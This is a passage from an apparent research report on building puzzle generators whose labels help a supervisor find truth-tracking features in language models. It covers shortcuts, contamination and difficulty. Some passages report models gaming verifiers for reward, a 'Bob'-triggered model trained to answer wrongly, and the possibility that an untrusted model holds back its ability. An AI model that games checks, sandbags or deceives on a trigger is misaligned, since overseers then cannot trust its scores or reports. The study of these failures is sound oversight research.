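### The same problem in tests of language models

Generator traces also appear in recent tests of language models. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that more than 20 other studies have used. A typical question describes what influences what, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. A model can answer many of these questions just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase"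 or "decrease".

A *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was trained on surface features of the questions and answered correctly 87% of the time, roughly as often as current language models. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy when the questions left out the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which a proper calculation needs.

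Clarke and colleagues think that models probably learned these patterns from CLADDER questions in their training data. They showed that this is possible by training four smaller models on 2,000 labelled questions, which raised all four from scores between 52% and 64% to above 80%. The evidence that the leading models learned the patterns this way is weaker, because a capable model could infer without such training that comparing two numbers usually works. Either way, a high score on CLADDER is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

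A model can also score well by always giving the same answer. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 language models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. Most answered "satisfiable" at every clause density, so they were almost always right at a density of 3.5, below the satisfiability threshold, and almost always wrong at 5, above it.

They then made pairs that differ by a single edit, similar to NeuroSAT's, and gave credit only when a model got both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables and 35% on pairs with 50, but only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20% on pairs with 25 or more variables, though their ordinary accuracy stayed near 50%. GPT-5 dates from 2025,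 and newer models probably do better, but scoring by pairs is still a good way to detect a model that favours one answer.

### Scrambling names, order and signs

A puzzle maker should begin by scrambling everything that shouldn't matter. For a formula, this takes four steps:

1. Rename the variables at random.
2. Shuffle the clauses, and the literals within each clause.
3. Toss a coin for each variable. On heads, replace the variable with its negation throughout the formula and reverse its hidden value.
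4. Work out the labels again, because "variable 17 is true" becomes false if variable 17 was reversed.

This removes any fixed pattern in the answers. Without step 3, a model could score well by answering "true" every time if a programming error made most hidden values true. Shuffling also removes traces such as the fixed order that Davis worried about.

Scrambling doesn't remove planting bias, because the bias flips along with the signs. Suppose variable 17 is true in the hidden assignment and appears ten times plain and six times negated. Guessing its value by majority vote gives "true", which is correct. After a flip, its hidden value is false and it appears six times plain and ten times negated, so the majority vote gives "false", which is also correct.

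The maker of a graph puzzle needs to renumber its nodes and list its links in random order. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for puzzles about *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. For squares modulo N, the maker can multiply the number by a random square, but a semiprime on its own has nothing to scramble.

CLADDER replaced the nouns in some questions with nonsense words, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. This suggested that the models did not rely on surface wording, but it could not rule out guessing, because the shortcut was in the numbers, which stayed the same.

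### Simple classifiers and how many items they need

The maker should then try to predict the labels from simple counts. The table lists counts that would detect most of the traces described so far.

| Puzzle | What to give the classifier |
|---|---|
| Semiprimes | Length, first and last bits, remainders on division by small primes |
| Formulas | Number of clauses, share of negated literals, plain and negated appearances of the variable in question, clauses that share two or three variables |
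| Graphs | Number of links, highest and lowest degrees, triangles, four-link loops, largest eigenvalue |
| Wording | Length, number of negations, every number in the order it appears |

Both a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which can combine them, are worth using. In CLADDER, for example, the first probability is useful for guessing the answer only when combined with the second probability and the word "increase" or "decrease".

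Such classifiers find statistical patterns but can easily miss algebraic ones. If the puzzle maker forgot to exclude numbers with Jacobi symbol −1, a short calculation would settle many of the published statements, and a random forest might not detect this. The maker should therefore also run every fast method that applies to the puzzle, such as Gaussian elimination for formulas.

The maker has to train a classifier on one set of puzzles and test it on another. The size of the test set determines how small a lean it can detect. If the labels are balanced and the shortcut has accuracy p, the number of test items needed is about

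n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shortcut (80% power). For p = 0.52, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 0.02, so n is about 70², or 4,900.

| Accuracy of the shortcut | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.5% | 78,500 |

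Halving the lean quadruples the number of items needed. This is manageable for planted puzzles, because a generator can make 78,500 semiprimes without much trouble, but it is much harder for pairs that need a solver.

These numbers apply to independent items. If the maker asks about five variables in each formula, the classifier will tend to get several of them right or wrong together. If the correlation between those results is 0.1, the number of statements needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, from 4,900 to about 6,900. All statements about the same formula or semiprime also have to be in the same set, either training or test.

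Someone who tests 20 classifiers at the 5% level should expect one to look successful by luck. Testing each at the 0.25% level fixes this, but detecting a shortcut that guesses 52% of labels correctly then takes more items, about 9,300.

### Testing on a second generator

Counting finds only the traces that someone thought to count. Training a network on one generator's output and testing it on another's can reveal others, as it did for SimpleLogic and for integrals.

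Accuracy may also drop because the second generator's puzzles are harder. Scores on easy problems help test this explanation. The SimpleLogic network trained labels-first scored 69.2% on six-step problems from the other generator but only 53.0% on two-step problems. A network that was applying the rules would do better on the two-step problems.

The second generator has to build the answer differently from the first. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used two simple generators of route-finding problems in graphs, and a third designed so that rules of thumb wouldn't help. If formulas are small enough to solve, the maker can generate them at random and find their solutions with a solver. For semiprimes, using a separately written cryptographic library as the second generator would have exposed Blake's mistake at once.

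Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two generators can share a trace. For example, a majority vote probably also does better than chance on solver-found formulas, because every solution must make at least one literal true in each clause. Using more generators isn't conclusive either. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on both of their sets together, and it scored 95.6% on six-step problems of those two kinds. When they changed the labels-first generator slightly to allow more ways of proving each conclusion, the score fell to 55.2%.

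### Removing what a solver needs

The deletion test that Clarke and colleagues ran on CLADDER also works for planted puzzles. The puzzle maker removes information that any real solution requires, keeps the original label, and checks whether a classifier or language model can still predict it.

For the statement "variable 17 is true", the maker can delete every clause that doesn't contain variable 17. In a 3-SAT formula with 5.5 clauses per variable, this leaves about 16 clauses, far too few to determine the variable's value. If the maker used naive planting, a majority vote over whether each remaining clause contains the variable or its negation would still be right about 72% of the time. With the balanced mixes recommended earlier, accuracy should fall to about 50%.

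For a semiprime, the maker can replace the middle bits with random ones and keep the first 20 and last 20. The result is unrelated to the original factors, except through their size and last few bits. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from the ends of the number. Blake's network would probably have passed the 70% mark on these altered numbers, which would have shown that the labels could be guessed without factoring.

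### Whether accuracy falls as puzzles grow

Puzzles get harder to solve as they grow, but many shortcuts for guessing their labels keep working. At a fixed density, for example, majority votes on formulas and triangle counts on graph-colouring puzzles work as well on large puzzles as on small ones. If a model's accuracy stays flat as puzzles grow while a good solver's running time rises a thousandfold, the model is probably not solving them.

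The maker should change only the size and hold the density fixed. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, varied the density instead, in formulas with up to ten variables. Most models' accuracy dropped to about 10% near the satisfiability threshold and was much higher on either side. Real solvers also struggle near the threshold, but so would a guesser, because many assignments work far below it and "no solution" is nearly always correct far above it. One model, DeepSeek R1, did much better, and its accuracy didn't depend on how many assignments satisfied the formula, which is better evidence that it was searching.

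Larger puzzles are also longer, and a model may lose track of a long text for reasons unrelated to solving. Koussios and colleagues can adjust length and difficulty separately by adding parts to a Petri net that don't affect the answer. Someone generating formulas could similarly pad a small formula with easy clauses on new variables and compare it with a large one of the same length.

A model that solves puzzles would be less accurate on harder ones, but some shortcuts also get less accurate as puzzles grow. On *PetriBench*, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 96.4% on easy puzzles, 90.9% on medium ones and 77.8% on hard ones, where guessing would score about 25%. The accuracy of the SimpleLogic network that counted rules also fell, from 99.9% on problems that needed no steps to 95.5% on those that needed six.

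The strongest version of this check uses puzzles that nobody can solve. If a model without access to the stored answers judges statements about the factors of 2048-bit semiprimes better than chance, the labels almost certainly leak, because the only other explanation would be an unpublished way to factor such numbers.

### The limits of a clean result

A set of labels that passes all these checks may still have a shortcut. If a classifier scores exactly 50% on 4,900 items, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points either way, so a shortcut with 51% accuracy remains possible. Such a shortcut may not matter if the model gets 90% of the puzzles right, but it could if the model gets 53% right.

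The result also applies only to the features and methods tried. Pacchiardi and colleagues searched many benchmarks for surface features that predict the answers, and judged CLADDER one of the least vulnerable. Clarke and colleagues later examined CLADDER, and the random forest reached 87%. A large language model can combine far more features than a random forest, so it may find a shortcut that every classifier missed.

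A clean result also doesn't show how a model reached its correct answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve science problems by trying out possibilities or guessing, instead of using the reasoning the test was meant to measure. This is less of a concern for trusted labels, because a model that finds a factor by trying thousands of divisors has still found it, and its activations may represent the correct answer. Guessing is still a concern, but if the labels are balanced and there is no shortcut, a guess is right only half the time.

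Even puzzles based on hard-core bits or squares modulo a semiprime need these checks, because the guarantee that their labels are hard to guess applies to the mathematics, not to the program that generates the puzzles.

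## What fresh generation protects against, and what it does not

A model can also get a label right because it saw the puzzle, or something like it, in training. It may have seen the exact puzzle (the *instance*), perhaps with its answer. It may also have trained on other puzzles from the same *generator*, or learned about the *problem family*, for example from textbooks on factoring. Generating a new puzzle after training ends rules out only exposure to the instance, and only if the generator can make far more puzzles than the model could have seen.

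### Counting the possible puzzles

Only 75 primes have exactly 10 bits (521 to 1021), so there are 75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775 pairs of different primes to multiply, and a model could memorise all the products. About 2^120.5 primes have exactly 128 bits, which give about 2^240 products, too many to memorise.

If a model has trained on T random puzzles out of S equally likely ones, the chance that a new puzzle repeats one of them is about 1 − e^(−T/S). The table uses T = 1,000,000.

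| Puzzle | Possible puzzles | Chance that a new one is a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two 10-bit primes | 2,775 | Almost certain |
| Product of two 16-bit primes | about 4.6 million | 20% |
| Product of two 32-bit primes | about 5 × 10^15 | 2 in 10 billion |
| Product of two 128-bit primes | about 2^240 | about 1 in 10^66 |

The parts of a puzzle also have to be too numerous to memorise. A model that has memorised the 75 ten-bit primes can factor any of their products by trying each prime, even if that product was not in its training data. Crosswords have a similar weakness. In Enigmata, a public collection of puzzle generators, 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in the test crosswords also appeared word for word in the training crosswords (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*).

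People who build generators sometimes overlook the limit on how many different puzzles a generator can produce. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators and states that it never produces two identical puzzles. This can't be true of its smaller puzzles. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the library's version of the 24 game, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Training used 16,000 puzzles (500 steps of 32), but the numbers ran from 1 to 10, which allows only 10,000 ordered sets of four, or 715 if order doesn't matter. *LoGRA* (2026) drew 5,000 training puzzles for each of eight tasks from the same library, then removed duplicates and any that also appeared in the test set. Four tasks still had all 5,000, but one had only 4,334.

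### How fresh puzzles stop being fresh

A program whose random numbers all come from a 32-bit seed can make at most 4.3 billion different puzzles, however long the primes are. Researchers often fix the seeds so that others can repeat an experiment. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), for example, makes each puzzle from two size settings and a seed from a list. But if a supervisor runs a public generator with its usual settings and a popular seed such as 0 or 42, the "new" puzzles may be ones a developer has already used for training. The long, secret seed recommended for formulas avoids this too.

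Any fixed set of puzzles can also leak over time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point even about FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose problems were unpublished when it came out. Some test makers add a *canary string*, an unusual piece of text that developers can use to filter the test out of their training data, but this works only if they do so.

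Testing a model can also leak the puzzles, because a company may store the questions people send to its models and train later models on them. A supervisor should therefore use each puzzle on only one generation of models. Semiprimes need extra care because a supervisor may use one semiprime for thousands of statements about squares, and leaking its factors would reveal all those labels.

Generated puzzles are also better than recent human-written ones for detecting whether a model has trained on a published set. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected human-written puzzles from a website, including 254 posted after the training cutoffs of six of the nine tested models. The paper calls these 254 a useful but not decisive check, partly because a lower score on them could mean that the puzzles had become harder. A supervisor with a generator can make two sets with the same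 settings, publish one and keep the other secret. The two sets are equally hard on average, so a later model that scores clearly better on the published set has probably trained on it.

### Reinforcement-learning gains on familiar tests

A dispute over reinforcement learning shows how much contamination can distort results. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. In 2025, researchers reported that Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers.

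In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had already seen the tests. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test, and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

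They then wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. The training experiments used the 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 of each for training and 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outperformed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

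Wu and colleagues concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from memorised answers. Their comparison has a weakness, because the new problems were also scored differently. These problems had long decimal answers that the model almost never got exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers instead of using the usual all-or-nothing scoring. The experiment with incomplete problems is stronger evidence of contamination because it involved no extra training.

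In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the same Qwen model. They copied activations from a version trained with misleading rewards into the original, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer. They could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers. They treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, so some of these questions may be ones it had learned to solve.

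A feature that tracks a generator's traces could be mistaken for one that tracks truth. So could a feature that tracks remembered answers, but only on puzzles from the training data. *LaRA* (2026) also finds signs of memorised reinforcement-learning data in a model's internal representations, and reports that these signs reveal contamination more reliably than the model's outputs do.

However, contamination doesn't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to train OLMo-2, an open model with many released versions from different stages of its training. The version from the end of the main training stage solved 2.5% of the problems before this training. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3.

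The next stage used more carefully selected data, including data aimed at particular tasks. An early version from that stage started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached at least 59%. But for some other versions from this stage, random rewards lowered the average score by up to 11.8 points.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random text fragments but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have memorised answers to newly generated problems, and the random fragments contained no problems to learn from. A plausible explanation is that the model could already do this kind of arithmetic and training made it use that ability more often.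 Fresh generation does not remove this familiarity with a problem family.

### Generators as training material

Developers now train models on puzzle generators, so a supervisor can't assume that a public generator is new to a model. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) released *Enigmata*, a set of programs that generate 36 types of puzzle and check the answers. According to the project page, ByteDance Seed's researchers added these puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a 200-billion-parameter model, and its scores on mathematics and science tests improved. Reasoning Gym's generators are also meant for training. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps generating new puzzles at the edge of what the model can do.

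Satisfiability puzzles have become training material too. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, generate formulas and have a language model turn each one into a story with conditions. In October 2026, Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, used these stories to train Qwen3.5-9B to work with solvers:

1. They first trained the model on 1,260 synthetic puzzles with example programs that call a solver. The puzzles covered 16 tasks, such as the travelling salesman problem.
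2. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,575 SATBench puzzles. The model wrote programs, ran them and read the results before answering.
3. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. It earned another point if the formula in its program was logically equivalent to the original.

The table compares the results with those of ReTool, which trains a model to run code but does not reward it for using solvers or writing an equivalent formula. The reinforcement-learning data did not include Enigmata or AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

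| Test | Before training | ReTool | SAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATBench, 525 test puzzles | 14.1% | 83.5% | 97.2% |
| Enigmata, all puzzles | 33.9% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
| Enigmata, cipher puzzles | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% |
| Enigmata, logic puzzles | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Enigmata, grid puzzles | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | not reported | 88.3% |

The rise on SATBench overstates what the model learned about logic, because fewer than a fifth of its original responses had an answer in a readable format. The gains on Enigmata are better evidence, since those puzzles came from other generators and scores rose in all seven categories. The gain on AIME is four more correct answers in 240 attempts.

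SAT-RL mainly teaches a model to translate a puzzle into a program and let a solver find the answer. A supervisor who wants to read the answer from the model's activations may not find it there until the solver has run. SAT-RL's scores also don't show whether the model got better at solving puzzles without a solver.

### Better solvers or better guessers

Training a model on puzzles could make trusted labels more useful. The labels can be used to find a feature for truth only if the model works out some of the answers, and a model that hasn't been trained on puzzles may not solve any hard ones.

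The best evidence that puzzle training improves general problem solving comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics problems in this stage of training, then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad problems. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 16% to 23% after it learned to imitate another model's puzzle solutions. It then rose to 29% with ordinary reinforcement learning, or 36% with an added reward for unusual correct solutions. Habits specific to a puzzle generator are unlikely to help with olympiad mathematics. But some of the improvement may have come from the other model's way of reasoning, because the training began by copying its worked solutions.

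Stojanovski and colleagues also report broad gains. When they trained a small Qwen2.5 model on algorithmic puzzles, its score on algebra puzzles rose from 24% to 53%. Some other scores fell slightly; training on algebra, for example, lowered the score on visual pattern puzzles by 2.3 points. After training on mathematical puzzles, the same model gained 9.7 points on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, while a Llama model gained only 1.1. Given what Wu and colleagues found about larger Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, some of the Qwen model's gain may come from better recall of memorised problems.

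The opposite worry is that a model trained on rewards learns whatever the generator and its checking program happen to accept. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a task in which models must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed each train's direction instead, which satisfied the checking program without stating any rule. Models without such training didn't do this. Sun and Meel saw something similar when they stopped rewarding equivalent formulas. The model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the small reward for running code.

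A faulty generator makes this worse. Xu and colleagues found two sign errors in the program that decided whether Enigmata's sliding-tile puzzles could be solved. As a result, 3,070 of 6,024 boards had no solution, and a model could earn about half the available reward by always answering "no solution".

Even successful training can make a model depend on what it has practised. Maniparambil and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles made their model 70% less likely to propose a tentative idea on olympiad problems and 80% less likely to abandon a failed approach. They suggest that the model had learned to recognise the right approach to the training puzzles, so it no longer needed to explore. The reward for unusual solutions largely restored both behaviours.

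The type of puzzle probably determines whether training teaches a model to solve or to guess. A model trained on naively planted formulas can earn rewards by majority vote, which makes labels from that generator less trustworthy. There is no known shortcut for recognizing squares modulo a well-made semiprime, so training should help a model only when the semiprime is small enough to factor.

### Private generators

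A new generator gives a supervisor puzzles whose biases the model has had no chance to learn. It helps only if it hides the solution in a different way, not if it just puts the same planted formulas in new stories. New generators may also become harder to find. *ReSyn* (2026) uses language models to write puzzle generators and their checking programs automatically, so a developer may already have trained the model on something close to the supervisor's private design.

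Generating fresh puzzles cannot remove a model's prior exposure to the problem family. This exposure is mostly welcome for trusted labels, because a model that has never read about factoring is unlikely to factor anything difficult. But it also lets a model easily recognise the puzzles as tests, since people rarely ask whether a number is a square modulo a 600-digit semiprime for any other reason.

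Keeping a generator private makes its mistakes harder to find. Enigmata had been public for almost 18 months when Xu and colleagues reported their corrections. Besides the unsolvable boards, they removed 13,664 duplicate training puzzles and 499 puzzles that didn't have a unique answer. They also repaired the checking programs for 13 types of puzzle. The magic square checker rejected 48.8% of its own stored answers, and the Hamiltonian path checkers never accepted "no path" as an answer. Sun and Meel had used Enigmata as a test a month earlier, so some of these errors may have affected their scores. If a private generator had such faults, the supervisor would rely on wrong labels, and no outsider could point this out.

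For semiprimes, the supervisor can avoid this problem by publishing the program and keeping only the seed and the primes secret. Knowing the program doesn't help anyone guess which of 2^240 products it will make. Outsiders can also check the code for mistakes like the one that gave away Blake's labels. Publishing a formula generator is riskier because developers could train on its planting bias. The supervisor could instead let a few outside reviewers inspect the code, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and labels before testing the model. Releasing both after the test would let anyone check the labels and confirm that nobody had changed them, but the supervisor would then need a new generator for the next model.

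## Setting the difficulty and choosing among candidate truth features

A trusted label helps a supervisor find the feature that carries the model's belief only if the model knows the answer. When the model has to guess, that feature matches balanced labels only half the time, just like a feature that tracks nothing. If the model knows the answers to a share k of the statements and guesses the rest at random, its belief feature matches a share 1/2 + k/2 of the labels, which is 65% for a model that knows 30% of the answers.

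A puzzle can also be too easy. If the supervisor can work out the answer, a feature that tracks what people would say matches the labels as well as one that tracks truth. The useful puzzle sizes are therefore those the model can solve but the supervisor can't solve unaided.

The minimum difficulty depends on which rival feature the supervisor wants to rule out. Nobody can solve a 3-SAT formula with 25 variables and about 107 clauses at a glance, so it rules out a feature that tracks snap judgements. But a patient person could probably solve it in an afternoon, so a feature that tracks careful human judgement would still match the labels.

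### When the answer becomes available

The upper limit on difficulty depends on when the supervisor reads the model's activations. The model may have the answer as soon as it reads the statement, only after it writes out some reasoning, or only after it runs a solver.

A language model has a fixed number of layers between reading a statement and producing the next word, so it has to write out any chain of steps too long to fit in them. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a test of this limit in which Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, learned to write out completed Sudoku grids with no reasoning. It solved 98.6% of grids with one randomly placed blank, 55.9% with 16 blanks and 8.7% with 32. It solved none of 256 real puzzles, which had 56 blanks on average and needed long chains of deduction.

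A model may be able to tell whether a true-or-false statement about one cell is correct even when it can't solve the whole puzzle. If mistakes in different cells were independent, a model that solved 8.7% of the grids with 32 blanks would fill each blank correctly about 93% of the time.

Larger models have the same difficulty without written reasoning. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of the puzzles with its reasoning switched off and 27% at maximum effort. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that, on chains of stated equivalences, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning failed as soon as a problem needed more than one step, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate below 1%.

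Most methods for finding truth-like features read the model's activations before it has written anything. On hard puzzles, those activations may not contain the answer yet. Reading the activations after the model has reasoned fixes this, but adds another feature that could be mistaken for the truth feature, one that represents what the preceding text concluded. When the model reasons honestly, this feature matches the model's belief on every statement.

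To separate the two, the supervisor needs labels for cases in which the model writes something it knows to be wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

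They measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the correct answers scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, with 81% on addition and 49% on subtraction. Consistency search over all the examples recovered 15%, using labels only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". These results suggest that labels on easy questions can help find a feature that stays accurate when the model's output is wrong.

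Models can handle a much wider range of puzzles when they use a solver. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for disguised versions of classic problems, then ran the programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test for 76.9% of the 3-SAT statements and 97.4% of the 2-SAT statements, where each clause has two literals and a fast method exists. Across all 12 problem families, its programs passed for 68.4% of the NP-complete versions and 94.4% of the easy ones.

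Time limits explain few of the failures, since giving the programs ten times as long raised accuracy on the NP-complete versions only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Runtime errors were the most common failure on these versions, and nearly half of those errors came from malformed or incomplete code. A supervisor who provides a working solver and an undisguised formula could avoid many of these failures.

If people can use a solver, a feature that looks like truth may instead track what a person with a computer would find. Puzzles that a computer can solve won't distinguish that feature from truth.

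### Where 2026 models stand

The table shows results for models that wrote out their reasoning but had no solver. The second row covers ten of the 21 puzzle types in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

| Test | Model | Results, from easier to harder |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, both formulas in a pair correct (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 79% with 25 variables, 35% with 50 |
| Ten types of logic puzzle (*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*) | GPT-5 | 100% on trivial puzzles, 76% on easy, 66% on normal, 8% on hard |
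| Pencil puzzles (Waugh) | Best model for each type | 100% on norinori, 33% on Sudoku, 13% on country |
| Grid puzzles, October 2026 (*Lattice Deduction Transformers*) | GPT-6 Astra | 100% on hard Snowflake Sudoku, 68% on Sudoku-Extreme, 26% on 30 × 30 mazes |

These numbers go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each failed all 200 of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles they attempted. By October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a sample of 50, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. A puzzle size that a model can't solve when a supervisor designs the puzzles may be well within its ability a few months later.

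Performance often falls steeply over a small range of sizes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on long logic proofs, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest ones. The decline isn't always regular. GPT-5 solved all five normal Sudokus but none of the five easy ones, where it wrote only about 800 tokens per puzzle.

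A failure also doesn't always mean that the model didn't know the answer. In the maze test, each of the three October models returned a malformed grid for 16 to 18 of the 50 mazes, usually because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A true-or-false question would avoid this problem. Checking intermediate steps also helps. When Waugh let GPT-5.2 make moves one at a time and ask which rules it had broken, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the 84 puzzles it attempted both ways. Even so, 49% of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model. Waugh didn't measure how well people do on the puzzles, so the results don't show whether any puzzle was too hard for a person but solvable by a model.

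Neither the size of a puzzle nor the time a solver takes predicts a model's limit well. In Waugh's tests, the number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation in success rates. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT with 50 variables, so the length of the formula wasn't the main obstacle on 3-SAT.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with almost the same clause density, one that requires extremely long resolution proofs and one that has short proofs. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose typically ran into 5,550 contradictions on the first kind and 117 on the second. But the difference in accuracy between the two kinds was not consistent across the three language models. Compared with their accuracy on the first kind, Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on the second, Mistral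 Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, and Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate.

Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in some well-known formulas that encode the problem of fitting pigeons into too few holes. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%, though the logic was unchanged. These models were weak at the task and often did worse than chance, so stronger reasoning models may behave differently. Still, a supervisor should measure the model's own success rate on scrambled puzzles of several sizes shortly before using the labels.

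Asking only for a verdict can make that success rate look too high. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, so it would look very accurate on planted formulas, which are all satisfiable. Requiring the model to give the satisfying assignment or the factors removes lucky guesses. This gives an estimate of k, but an untrusted model could hold back, in which case its true k would be higher than the estimate.

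### Why hardness proofs don't cover these sizes

Theoretical results about hardness apply to large puzzles, but the model has to be able to solve the puzzles that supply the labels, which limits their size. For example, squares modulo a semiprime N are hard to recognise only when N is hard to factor, and a home computer can factor a 59-digit semiprime in one second. A program that was good at guessing which numbers are squares at that size would not contradict any accepted belief about hardness.

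The recommended 4-SAT mix has the same problem. The theorem protects it against statistical methods only when a formula with n variables has fewer than about n^1.5 clauses. At 11 clauses per variable, the formula has 11n clauses, which, ignoring constants and logarithms, is more than n^1.5 whenever n is below 121. A formula with 50 variables has 550 clauses, above the barrier of about 354, so the theorem gives no reason to think that its solution is hidden. GPT-5's range on 3-SAT ended at roughly this size.

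Theory can also make puzzles seem easier than they are. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make any formula of usable size easier to solve.

At usable sizes, then, evidence that the puzzles have no shortcuts has to come from tests. The supervisor should run the classifiers, the second generator and the deletion test on puzzles of the same size as those that will supply the labels, because small puzzles can have shortcuts that large ones lack, such as a list of primes short enough to memorise.

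The conflict is mildest for semiprimes when the model can run code. A home computer factors a 100-digit semiprime in under eight minutes, while the network that O'Donoghue and colleagues trained did no better than guessing at 68 bits, or 21 digits. A model that gets statements about 100-digit semiprimes right after running a factoring program has almost certainly used the factors, but the drawback is that its knowledge comes from the program.

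### Choosing a candidate

Once the size is set, the selection itself is simple:

1. Collect candidate features without using any labels, for example by repeated consistency search, and fix the list.
2. Generate new balanced statements, and record every candidate's verdict at the same point in the model's processing.
3. Score each candidate by the share of labels it matches.
4. Keep the best one.
5. Generate more statements and check that its score holds up.

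In the best case, the model knows every answer, one candidate feature matches its belief perfectly, and the others are no better than coin tosses. Each of the others then matches all n labels with probability 2^−n. With 1,024 candidates, Burns's generous upper figure, the chance that any of the other 1,023 ties with the true feature is at most 1,023 × 2^−n, which falls below 1% at n = 17.

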